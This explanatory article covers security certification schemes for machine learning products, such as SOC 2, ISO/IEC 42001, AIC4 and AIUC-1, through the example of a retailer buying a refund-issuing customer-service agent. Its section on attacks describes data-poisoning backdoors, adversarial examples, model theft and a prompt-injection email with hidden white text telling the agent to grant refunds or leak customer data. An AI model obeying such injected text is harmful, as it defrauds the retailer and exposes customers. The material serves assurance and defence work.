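# Security certification and assurance standards for machine learning products

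## What does certifying the security of a machine learning product involve?

In security certification, an independent body examines a product or an organisation against written requirements and then formally states that it meets them. A machine learning product is software in which at least one component, the model, learned its behaviour from data instead of being explicitly programmed. Buyers and regulators want proof that such products withstand attack, but no single certificate is generally accepted as that proof.

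Suppose an online retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent from an AI vendor. The vendor rents access to a language model trained by an AI developer, writes instructions for it, gives it the retailer's policy documents to consult, and connects it to the retailer's order system. The agent can read an email about a lost parcel, look up the order and issue a refund without human involvement. Before signing, the retailer asks the vendor to show that the agent is secure.

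### What a certificate could cover

The vendor could answer with evidence about any of four things:

- its own organisation, meaning whether staff follow defined processes for matters such as granting access and handling incidents (SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates are of this kind);
- the software around the model, such as the login page and the code that connects the agent to the order system;
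- the model, meaning how it responds to hostile inputs;
- the deployed system, meaning the model together with the vendor's instructions, the retailer's documents and the power to issue refunds.

Good evidence about one of these proves little about the others. A vendor with excellent internal procedures can still sell an agent that a customer can persuade to give an undeserved refund. Arrangements like the retailer's are common, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A few general-purpose models support many applications, so a weakness in one model can affect every product built on it. Each product also adds its own risks.

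A risk table in *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), by the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, shows how much the setting matters. The table lists a publicly available online service, queries from the internet, unlimited queries and decisions that the AI takes on its own as high risk. The retailer's agent may have all of these. If the retailer caps the number of messages and has an employee oversee refunds, two of the ratings drop to medium even though the model is unchanged, so a certificate for the model alone would not reflect the difference.

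Some newer certifications cover the deployed system. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have joined to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems.

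### Declarations, attestations and certificates

Assurance is justified confidence that a security claim is true, together with the evidence that supports it. How much confidence a document deserves depends partly on who issued it. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides the standard vocabulary for this.

A vendor that assesses its own product and announces the result makes a declaration, often called a self-declaration. If a consultant does the assessment on the vendor's behalf and under its control, ISO still counts it as the vendor's own. The retailer can also assess the product, for example by sending the vendor a list of questions. Certification requires a body that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the product. Third-party certification carries the most credibility because of this independence, according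 to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explanatory article from the American National Standards Institute.

In ISO's vocabulary, "attestation" means issuing any statement that requirements have been met, whoever issues it. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for an auditor's signed opinion on a company's description of its controls. Software buyers usually see the word used in this narrower sense, as in a SOC 2 report. Licensed independent accountants carry out the SOC 2 assessment against criteria from the AICPA. The AICPA opened a consultation on changes to these criteria in October 2026, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026).

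Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the best-known international scheme for certifying the security of products. An accredited evaluation laboratory checks the vendor's security claims about one exact version and configuration of the product.

In every scheme, the assessor checks only stated requirements. ISO notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If the agent leaks customer records, the retailer will have to rely on its contract with the vendor and on the law.

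### Who checks whom, and who pays

The retailer cannot easily judge whether a certification body is competent, so accreditation bodies assess this. They issue accreditation, a formal statement that a certification body or evaluation laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another through peer review. Since 1 January 2026, a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has run the worldwide arrangement under which they recognise each other's accreditations. It replaced two older bodies, one for laboratories and one mainly for certification.

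The vendor pays the certification body that judges it, while the retailer, who relies on the result, is not that body's client. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016), an accreditation body's summary of the standard for those who certify management systems, lists payment by the client as a threat to impartiality. Italy's accreditation body, ACCREDIA (2019), adds that the threat depends on the size of the business. A certification body with few clients needs to keep them all, and one that works mainly for a single large client is even more exposed. The standard allows clients to pay, but the certification body is expected to show that its decisions rest on objective evidence.

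Allegations from March 2026 suggest how the chain could break. An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of steering customers to audit firms that approved the reports without properly checking them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as unproven, but warns that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them, which here would include the retailer.

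### How someone might attack the agent

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model produces a wrong output. If the agent accepts photographs of damaged goods, a fraudster could alter the pixels in a photo of an intact vase until the agent classifies it as broken. In the standard demonstration, researchers altered stop signs so that image models classified them as speed limit signs.

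Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. AI developers collect text from across the web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a training dataset points to and replace its content. The planted material can create a backdoor, which makes the model behave as the attacker chose when it encounters a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the model behaves normally without the phrase. Researchers have shown that backdoors can survive further training by a downstream company, so the vendor could inherit one without knowing.

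In model theft, an attacker sends a model many carefully chosen queries and works out its internal structure or parameters from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered part of the internals of commercial language models in this way. The AI developer suffers the direct loss, but the retailer is also at risk because an attacker can test attacks on an approximate copy and then use the successful inputs on the real agent.

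Models also memorise fragments of their training data. If the vendor trained the agent further on the retailer's old customer conversations, someone who enters the start of a message might get the rest back, including another customer's address. This attack is called training data extraction, and it works better the more the attacker already knows.

Prompt injection is the attack most relevant to this product. A customer's email could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to approve a refund or forward another customer's order history. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues find that current defences do not fully protect against prompt injection, and suggest that designers assume such attacks will be possible and limit the damage they can do.

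Finally, the agent is software and can have the usual flaws, such as an outdated library, a badly protected database or a password stored in the wrong place. Established security testing deals with these. The Federal Office for Information Security warns that such methods cannot fully protect against the attacks on the model itself, and that techniques for testing software do not transfer directly to AI systems.

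### Why machine learning strains certification

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the problem, describes a traditional certification scheme as a triple ⟨*p*, *ToC*, *E*⟩, where *p* is the property to certify, *ToC* is the target of certification, and *E* is the procedure for collecting evidence, such as a set of test cases. An authority fixes all three, and an accredited laboratory carries out *E*. For the retailer, *p* might be that no customer can obtain another customer's orders, *ToC* might be the current release of the agent, and *E* might be several thousand test conversations.

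They argued that no existing scheme could be adapted to machine learning. Existing schemes expected the target to have clear, deterministic behaviour, which a model lacks. Properties such as robustness had no agreed definition. Existing schemes also gathered evidence by testing an application's interfaces, which leaves out the training data. They noted that applications also contain models within models, but left this difficulty for later work. They proposed certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately, each with its own property, target and evidence.

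Anisetti and colleagues tried the certification scheme on a malware detector to test whether it could withstand attackers who disguise their programs. The training data passed because a search found no poisoned samples. The training process failed because it used neither of the two hardening techniques that the scheme required. To pass the model test, the detector had to catch more than 95% of the disguised malware, but it caught none. The researchers attribute this to the missing techniques, though they don't report retraining the detector with them to confirm it. The trial covers only one product and one kind of attack, but it does show that a model can fail even when its training data passes.

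These difficulties arise because nobody can write a complete specification of a machine learning product's correct behaviour, test results are statistical, and behaviour can change with each retraining.

A complete specification lets engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and trace the code back again, as they do under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this breaks down for a neural network because its behaviour depends on numerical weights that no requirements document specifies. According to an earlier aviation report that it quotes, "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." The retailer can write that the agent should grant refunds only where policy allows, but it cannot list every email that might arrive and the right response to each. No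 test set covers a meaningful share of the possible inputs. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) calculated that even BERT, a language model tiny by today's standards, accepts up to 2^7680 distinct inputs, a number with more than 2,300 digits.

Testers therefore work with samples, and their results are statistical. Suppose the vendor wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent mishandles fewer than 2% of ordinary emails. A test of 149 randomly chosen emails with no errors would be enough, because if the true error rate were exactly 2%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* emails would be 0.98^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 149. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so the same email can get a good answer in one run and a bad one in the next.

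A worse problem for security is that attackers do not choose their emails at random. Adversarial examples rarely occur by chance, as Berghoff and colleagues point out, but an attacker can search for them efficiently. An agent could pass the 149-email test easily and still fail every time against one particular message. Berghoff and colleagues also thought that certification of AI systems might never offer more than probabilistic guarantees, and compared it to a driving test, which enforces a standard without guaranteeing that the driver will never cause an accident.

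Retraining puts even those results in doubt, because findings about robustness hold for only one version of a model. Berghoff and colleagues expected that repeating the evaluation for each new version could be expensive. In the retailer's case, the AI developer may update the underlying model without any change to the vendor's own code. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns machines such as robots and vehicles, concludes that a certificate based only on a snapshot from before deployment is poorly suited to such systems. It proposes tying each safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, so that assessors need to recheck only the claims that an update affects.

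*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a statistical version of that idea. The company making an update declares in advance which inputs it should affect, then runs the old and new models side by side on real traffic and counts changes outside the declared area. Certifying that these stay below 2%, with a 5% risk of error, takes at least 149 samples, by the same arithmetic as above. The proposed method needs 451 even when it finds no stray changes, because it lets the company check the running count at any time and stop once the result is good enough. In simulations that did this with an ordinary confidence bound, recalculating it every five samples, 33% of updates exactly at the 2% limit passed, instead of the intended 5%. The method assumes that inputs are independent draws from the same traffic, so a new weakness to one carefully worded email would hardly show up in the count.

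## What do AI vendors' certificates attest?

Most certificates that AI vendors show their customers concern how a company operates. An auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, but nobody tests the model by attacking it. Some newer schemes include criteria written for AI. Under one of them, AIUC-1, the scheme's owner runs test attacks on the product every three months.

Suppose the vendor of the customer-service agent sends the retailer a SOC 2 report, certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and an AIUC-1 certificate. Vendors pay for these largely because corporate buyers ask for them before signing a contract. The retailer could easily assume the assessors checked more than they did.

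### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

A SOC 2 report covers controls, which are safeguards such as closing a departing employee's accounts or having a second engineer review each code change. The report always covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. In a Type 1 report, an accountant assesses the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over several months. Vendors usually commission a new report every year.

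A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion, not a simple pass or fail. The accountant lists exceptions, such as two former employees whose accounts stayed open, and qualifies the opinion if the exceptions are serious enough. A vendor with a qualified opinion can still truthfully announce that it has a SOC 2 report, so the retailer needs to read the report.

The vendor also chooses its auditor. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. He also notes that SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls but not risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. An accountant may accept a penetration test of the vendor's network as evidence, but the SOC 2 criteria do not require anyone to test a model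 by attacking it.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation identifies and deals with its security risks. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body audits the organisation every year. The audit depends heavily on which risks the vendor has identified. If the vendor's risk register includes prompt injection, the auditor can check that someone is responsible for it and that the planned safeguards exist. If the register omits prompt injection, a good auditor may ask why, but the audit includes no test of the agent that would expose the gap.

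An auditor who finds a serious departure from the standard records a major nonconformity, which the company must correct to obtain or keep its certificate. The certification body can also suspend a certificate. At TÜV NORD, a large German certification body, the reviewer who decides on a suspension must not be one of the auditors who visited the company (*Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*).

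### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to the management of AI. It covers, for example, who approves a new use of AI, how the organisation assesses its effects on people, and how staff monitor a system after release. An auditor might check that the vendor has a procedure for testing the agent before each release, and use the vendor's records to confirm that staff followed it. The auditor does not repeat the tests. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the American audit firm Schellman, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for how an organisation governs AI as a whole, and suggests a separate assessment for individual agents. Schellman sells both kinds of audit, but Zeltser also describes the standard as aimed at the management system and not at what an agent does.

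A certification body that knows little about machine learning could miss a weak procedure. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The summary in *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, from the standards seller iTeh, lists requirements on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability, and the AI knowledge of auditors and technical experts. Accreditation bodies then check that certification bodies comply. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires certification bodies to have a legally enforceable contract with each client and to keep the authority to grant, refuse, suspend or restore a certificate. These rules should make auditors better informed, but the auditors will still be examining a management system.

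Audits are infrequent compared with how often models change. startiso's *Module 5*, an online training course, places the first follow-up audit nine to twelve months after certification and the next at 21 to 24 months. An AI developer may replace the agent's underlying model several times between audits, and the auditor would see those updates only as entries in the vendor's records.

### HITRUST and STAR for AI

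HITRUST is an American organisation whose security certification is best known in health care. Its AI security certification adds requirements for AI systems to a general security assessment. Outside assessor firms check the evidence, and HITRUST reviews their work and issues the certificate.

A draft HITRUST requirement covers poisoning and evasion attacks (its term for adversarial examples). The organisation must evaluate whether it needs extra measures, such as adversarial training, in which a model learns to handle attack inputs by training on them. It must document the evaluation, repeat it at least every six months, revisit it after a security incident, and implement any measures it judges necessary.

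A vendor could satisfy this requirement with a reasoned decision that its product needs nothing more, and for some products that would be correct. An assessor can confirm that the evaluation took place and that any promised measures exist, but this does not show how often an attack on the model would succeed.

STAR is a public registry, run by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which cloud and AI companies publish information about their security controls. STAR for AI uses the Alliance's list of AI controls, the AI Controls Matrix. Entries provide different levels of assurance because a company can publish either a self-assessment, which in ISO's vocabulary is only a declaration, or the result of an independent audit. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that holders of AIUC-1 certificates could add that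 mark to their entries.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, which would apply to the retailer's vendor, tells auditors to look for records of penetration testing or red teaming (attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses) by independent specialists. The guidelines also call for independent audits at least once every 12 months. For companies that supply models, the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to check for senior sign-off, staff training and policies that cover automated model updates and retraining. An auditor who follows this guidance can learn that someone attacked the product, but will find it harder to judge from a record how good the attack was.

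### AIC4, and an attack on a text-recognition service

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in February 2021. The catalogue sets a baseline level of security that independent auditors can check across a service's life. It builds on C5, BSI's criteria for cloud services in general.

BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) includes a criterion, SR-02, that requires the provider to consider AI-specific attacks as part of the systematic risk management required by C5. A customer usually needs both audit reports, one for conventional IT security and one for the AI. According to the audit firm Rödl (2025), C5 results in an attestation under ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard. *BSI C5*, from the audit firm BDO, describes the same two types of report as SOC 2, one on design and one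 on effectiveness over a period.

Huawei's cloud business put its text-recognition service through an AIC4 assessment in December 2021. The service reads printed characters in images, such as the total on a photographed receipt. An account of the assessment is on the website of MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building machine learning models. It includes a figure for the service's performance under attack, which is rare in this field.

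Huawei's technical team attacked the service's models with its own testing tool. For the model that locates blocks of text in an image, the account gives an accuracy of only 66% under attack. It names three methods:

- a "noise check", which appears to mean adding disturbances to the image;
- PGD (projected gradient descent), which uses the model's internals to change pixels step by step towards a wrong answer while keeping the total change small;
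- PSO (particle swarm optimisation), which tries many altered images and moves them towards those that came closest to fooling the model.

The team then added a detector for adversarial examples and trained on altered copies of the data. Huawei reports that these techniques identify adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy, and the service passed.

The 66% measures how well a model located text in attacked images, while the 95% measures how well the new techniques recognised that an image had been attacked. The account doesn't give the text-locating model's accuracy after the repairs or without an attack. It also doesn't say how far the attackers could alter an image or whether they knew about the detector, which matters because an attacker who knows about it can search for an image that fools both the detector and the model.

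Still, the assessment seems to have given Huawei a reason to look for a weakness, and the company found one and worked on it. But Huawei's own engineers carried out the attacks in the account, so a customer would want to know how much of this work the auditor checked or repeated.

BSI wrote AIC4 for services that use standard machine learning methods and improve with training data. That description suits text recognition better than an agent that consults policy documents and issues refunds. Even so, *Explainable AI*, a brochure from the vendor Cognigy, advertises a customer-service automation platform that has undergone an AIC4 audit. BSI has since written criteria for more specific fields. *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, from the consultancy d-fine, introduces those for finance.

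### AIUC-1 and the certification of a single agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is an American start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. Its standard, AIUC-1, applies to one agent product at a time. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, and in July 2026 it sent a full copy to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that brings together financial regulators. The release of 15 July 2026, reproduced in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, has 51 requirements in force:

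- data and privacy (8), such as keeping one customer's data from reaching another;
- security (10), including defences against prompt injection and limits on what the agent can do;
- safety (12), which covers harmful answers and answers outside the agent's purpose;
- reliability (4), on invented answers and unsafe use of tools;
- accountability (15), such as keeping logs and planning for failures;
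- society (2), on misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

Some requirements are optional. A vendor can meet the two requirements on society by either implementing guardrails or documenting them, and Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the society domain. He gives the same advice about safety, but the current release requires outside testing in that domain at least every three months.

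The filing illustrates the standard with an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor would first show how it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the rate or value of transactions and records each tool use. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control. An independent tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. The tester's report would give the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and the remaining risk.

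### Who does the testing

AIUC runs the attacks. Auditors it has accredited assess the vendor's controls, and AIUC reviews their work and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first of these auditors. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor also examines production code, configuration and logs. BSI Group, a British certification company unrelated to the German agency, also markets the certification (on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

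AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and his colleague David Meyer described the certification process in *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded. A company often needs six months to prepare. The assessment then takes about eight weeks. AIUC runs its tests in the first four, and the auditor works after that. The vendor then receives a report of about a hundred pages, which it can share with customers. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and appends the results, and the vendor renews the certificate every year.

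Each test scenario combines a risk, such as leaking data, with a type of attack, such as encoding a request so that filters don't recognise it. AIUC selects a mix of scenarios that it considers representative of what the agent will face, and runs enough prompts to estimate how often the agent misbehaves. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack.

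If an agent resisted all 5,000 attempts chosen at random from some mix of attacks, the retailer could use the arithmetic from the 149-email test to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of attempts from that mix would succeed. If only 100 of the attempts concerned refunds, the limit for refund attacks alone would be about 3%. As in that test, neither figure applies to an attacker who searches for a message that works.

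The written requirements specify how often testing must happen but set no maximum success rate for attacks, so two certified agents could have quite different results. Before certification, the vendor fixes weaknesses that the tests reveal. It is less clear what happens if an agent fails a later quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period, and advises companies to ask their auditor.

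The retailer can't learn this from the public record and needs the report. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), which covers a customer-service agent much like the retailer's, describes the certification in general terms. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for a sales-coaching product, adds the version of the standard (1.0) and the date the entry was created or renewed, but contains no test results, model version or list of tools. Certified companies also receive a badge for their websites and sales material, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which makes another customer-service agent.

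Firms that profit from AIUC-1 make strong claims for it. Sensiba calls it the most technically grounded certification available for AI agents, and Dattani says AIUC must avoid "another SOC 2", a standard he thinks has weakened over time. The retailer can check for itself that AIUC-1 requires someone outside the vendor to attack the product, while SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not. The sales claims do not show whether the resulting certificates predict fewer breaches.

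### The link to insurance

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims. Dattani argues that this fails for AI because the products change too quickly, so three years of data on losses from ChatGPT would be little help in pricing the risk of a new coding agent. He says most large insurers have filed policy wording that excludes AI risks. AIUC's simulations are meant to substitute for past claims by estimating how often an agent will fail and what the failures will cost.

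Suppose tests suggest that one conversation in 2,000 ends in an undeserved refund, and that the average loss is £50. An agent handling a million conversations a year would lose about £25,000. An insurer could price that risk if the tests resemble real use, but the estimate could be far too low if a working trick for getting refunds spread on social media.

According to Dattani, insurers at Lloyd's of London have worked with AIUC on an errors-and-omissions policy for certified companies, which pays when a professional service or product fails a client. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a sales agent that exposes personal data, and reports that policies can cover both vendors and their customers. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025) explains that the cost and availability of cover depend on the audit results. For the retailer,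 a policy could be worth more than the certificate, because it may pay something when the agent fails. The retailer would have to check whether the policy covers its own losses, and up to what amount.

### Can AIUC judge its own customers?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. According to Schellman, AIUC's team also helps a company find and close gaps before testing it. Zeltser reports that the security researcher Zack Korman argues this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

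The rules for management-system certificates are stricter. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body from offering management-system consultancy, and an outside accreditation body checks the certification body's impartiality. AIUC-1's auditors answer to AIUC itself, so, as Zeltser puts it, AIUC calls the framework a standard on its own authority. AIUC's partnership with the AICPA could change this, depending on what powers the AICPA receives. Schellman presents itself as an independent assessor that does no consulting. Its independence matters for the controls it audits, but not for the attacks, which AIUC still runs.

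Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC also depends on the companies it judges, since a vendor may not apply if it expects to fail, or renew if it does fail.

Dattani answered on the podcast that AIUC performed every role at first because applying the standard quickly showed where it was unclear. The company has since brought in outside auditors and plans to open up the technical testing. For now it still does the testing itself because outsiders' work is hard to judge, with some tests running to thousands of lines of code. His main argument is that insurers pay AIUC for its certification data, so lenient certificates would lead to badly priced policies and hurt AIUC's income. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, made a similar case in The Star's *What if AI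 goes rogue?* (2025), saying that the people to trust with putting numbers on AI risks are "those with skin in the game".

The strength of this answer depends on how much AIUC loses when a certified agent fails. Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an intermediary that designs and prices the policies, while a licensed insurer issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on keeping losses low. If that is right, AIUC has a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than an insurer paying claims from its own funds. AIUC also collects certification fees from vendors that never buy a policy, and an overly generous certificate for one of them would hurt its reputation somewhat but would not reduce its commission.

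AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that AI developers should not choose their own safety auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers risk their own capital on their judgements. AIUC-1 also uses insurance, but participation is voluntary, the vendor picks the auditor, and another company reportedly carries most of the risk.

In its filing to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance and warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create false confidence in many places at once. The warning also applies to AIUC-1, because as long as one company tests every certified agent, an attack missing from that company's collection could go unnoticed in all of them.

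### What the retailer still has to ask

The vendor's folder gives the retailer some evidence on most of its questions, but leaves an important part of each one open.

| The retailer's question | Most relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor restrict which staff can see order data? | SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Whether they cover this product, and what exceptions the accountant found |
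| Is someone at the vendor responsible for AI risks such as prompt injection? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the safeguards work |
| Can a customer trick the agent into an undeserved refund? | AIUC-1 test results | How many attacks succeeded, and whether the tests used similar refund rules |
| Can one customer obtain another's orders? | AIUC-1 controls and test results | How the agent behaves once connected to the retailer's own order system |
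| Did anyone poison the model's training data? | The vendor's checks on the AI developer, which AIUC-1 requires | Nearly everything, since no AIUC-1 requirement deals specifically with poisoned training data |
| Do the results apply to today's model? | The latest quarterly retest | Any change made since then |

The largest gap in what the certificates cover is the connection to the retailer's own systems. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not show that a particular deployment is properly configured and controlled. It said that a new assessment should be prompted by changes to, among other things, the model version, the instructions, the documents that the agent consults, the connected systems and the agent's authority over transactions. The retailer will make several of these changes before the agent answers its first email, by loading its returns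 policy, connecting its order database and setting a refund limit.

Zeltser recommends that buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and ask for the evidence from the latest quarterly retest. He warns that a vague description such as "the agent" usually means the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use. The retailer could then test its own configured agent by attacking it, using invented customers and orders, before giving it access to real money.

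## How do companies vet AI vendors, and why does that act as a standard?

Before a company buys software, its purchasing, security and legal staff usually review the vendor. They question the vendor, read its audit reports and negotiate a contract. This review matters more for AI products because no certificate establishes whether a product withstands attack. Private buyers mostly choose their own questions, but the questions are so similar that vendors prepare answers in advance. The questions have become a de facto standard, which vendors meet because buyers demand it, though no standards body or law imposes it.

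### Sorting the purchase by risk

The review begins when the retailer's customer-service manager asks to buy the agent. The security team first decides how thorough to be, since a tool that suggests meeting times needs less scrutiny than one that pays out money. RockCyber, a security consultancy, advises buyers to write one paragraph on what the AI does, what data it touches, whether a person reviews its output before anything happens, and whether it influences decisions about people. Buyers use the paragraph to place the product in one of three risk tiers. An internal drafting aid that handles no sensitive data is low risk. A product that takes in customer data is medium risk if a person reviews its highest-impact outputs. A product is high risk if it handles regulated data, makes automated decisions about people, or can act on its own. The manager also signs the paragraph, which leaves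 a record of what the agent was supposed to do.

Banks and insurers have a more formal template from FS-ISAC, a membership body through which financial companies share security information. Under its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), the buyer rates five things from 1 to 3: the intended use, the product's integration with the business, its use of confidential data, business resiliency, and the potential for exposure. The highest rating sets the level of the review, so a product with four 1s and one 3 gets the full Level 3 review even though its average rating is only 1.4.

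Level 1 is mainly for research and education. Level 2 is for products whose output feeds into business processes or whose users enter confidential data. Level 3 is for customer-facing content and critical processes, so it would apply to the retailer's agent. In the default template, questions about change management first appear at Level 3, although the model behind a Level 2 product can change just as often. Buyers can move questions between levels to correct this.

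### The questionnaire

The security team then sends the vendor a security questionnaire. Some buyers write their own, but many start from a shared one. The best known is the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, from the membership organisation Shared Assessments. Thousands of organisations use it, according to *Coming Soon*, Shared Assessments' announcement of the 2026 edition. According to Rescana, which sells vendor-risk software, the SIG Core version has several hundred questions in roughly twenty subject areas, which have included artificial intelligence since the 2025 edition. Macktez, an IT consultancy, says the shorter SIG Lite typically has 140 to 200 questions.

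The Cloud Security Alliance has a questionnaire for AI, the AI-CAIQ, which buyers can send to vendors and vendors can use to assess themselves (*AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ*, 2025). The current version has 320 questions, based on the 247 controls in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). Thirteen of those controls, about 5%, are in a section on model security, which covers poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of model weights. Other sections also contain controls written for AI, such as one on limits for agents, but the matrix includes all of the Alliance's older controls for cloud services. Many of the questions are therefore about encryption, staff and data centres rather than the model.

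Universities in the United States also have a shared questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). Its fourth version added questions about AI and privacy, according to the web page *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* from EDUCAUSE, the university IT association that publishes the toolkit.

In a 2021 thread titled *HECVAT* on the Educause Security Discussion mailing list, the head of information security at a Minnesota university wrote that most vendors needed a few attempts to give the answers he wanted. He was asking colleagues what to do about a vendor that refused to fill in the full questionnaire because it thought only buyers with sensitive data, such as card numbers, needed it. Only one other vendor had ever refused him outright.

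### Reports the vendor will share only in confidence

The vendor supports its answers with documents, which it usually releases only after the retailer signs a confidentiality agreement. Vendors often share completed questionnaires under the same terms. ClickPoint Software, a vendor that advises others on selling to universities, recommends sharing HECVAT answers privately because they describe a company's security controls in detail.

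The retailer's analyst first checks that the SOC 2 report covers the agent and not just an older product, then reads the exceptions. The analyst should also look for two parts that are easy to miss. One lists the controls the customer must operate itself, such as removing former employees' access. The other names the suppliers the accountant left out of the examination, which may include the AI developer. If so, the report provides no evidence about the company that trains the model.

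Macktez tells vendors that most large clients will accept a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report in place of a completed SIG Lite. This saves both sides work, and an accountant's tests are better evidence than the vendor's own answers. But SOC 2 does not cover prompt injection, so a buyer who accepts the report instead and sends no separate AI questions may learn nothing about it.

The vendor will probably also provide a summary of its latest penetration test, in which hired specialists tried to break into its systems. A typical summary is a few pages long and gives the tester's name, the dates, the systems tested, the number of weaknesses at each level of severity, and whether the vendor has fixed them. Vendors tend to withhold the full report because it would help an attacker.

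A vendor's penetration test may not have involved the model. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, publishes the minimum security controls it expects of its suppliers. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) added a requirement for a formal penetration-testing programme that covers applications, infrastructure and network security controls. A vendor could meet this requirement by testing only the agent's login page and servers. The retailer should therefore ask whether the testers sent hostile messages to the agent itself, which tools the agent could use during the test, and which model it ran on.

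### Questions about the model

Published templates give a fair picture of what buyers ask about AI:

- "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" is the sample question in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The vendor also has space to justify its answer and provide evidence.
- "Is there a process in place to log all AI model versions" begins a question from ProcessUnity, which runs a vendor-assessment platform and planned a new AI section with eight controls for March 2026.
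- Even a Level 1 review with the FS-ISAC template covers the identity of the underlying model and the vendor's notices on data privacy. Level 2 adds questions on how the vendor validates the model.

The vendor can answer all of these questions truthfully without revealing how often an attack on its agent succeeds. A log of model versions is useful, because the retailer can't interpret a test result without knowing which version the testers attacked. But the retailer would learn more by asking how many attempts to obtain an undeserved refund succeeded in the latest independent test, out of how many, and against which version. A vendor that has never run such a test would have to admit it.

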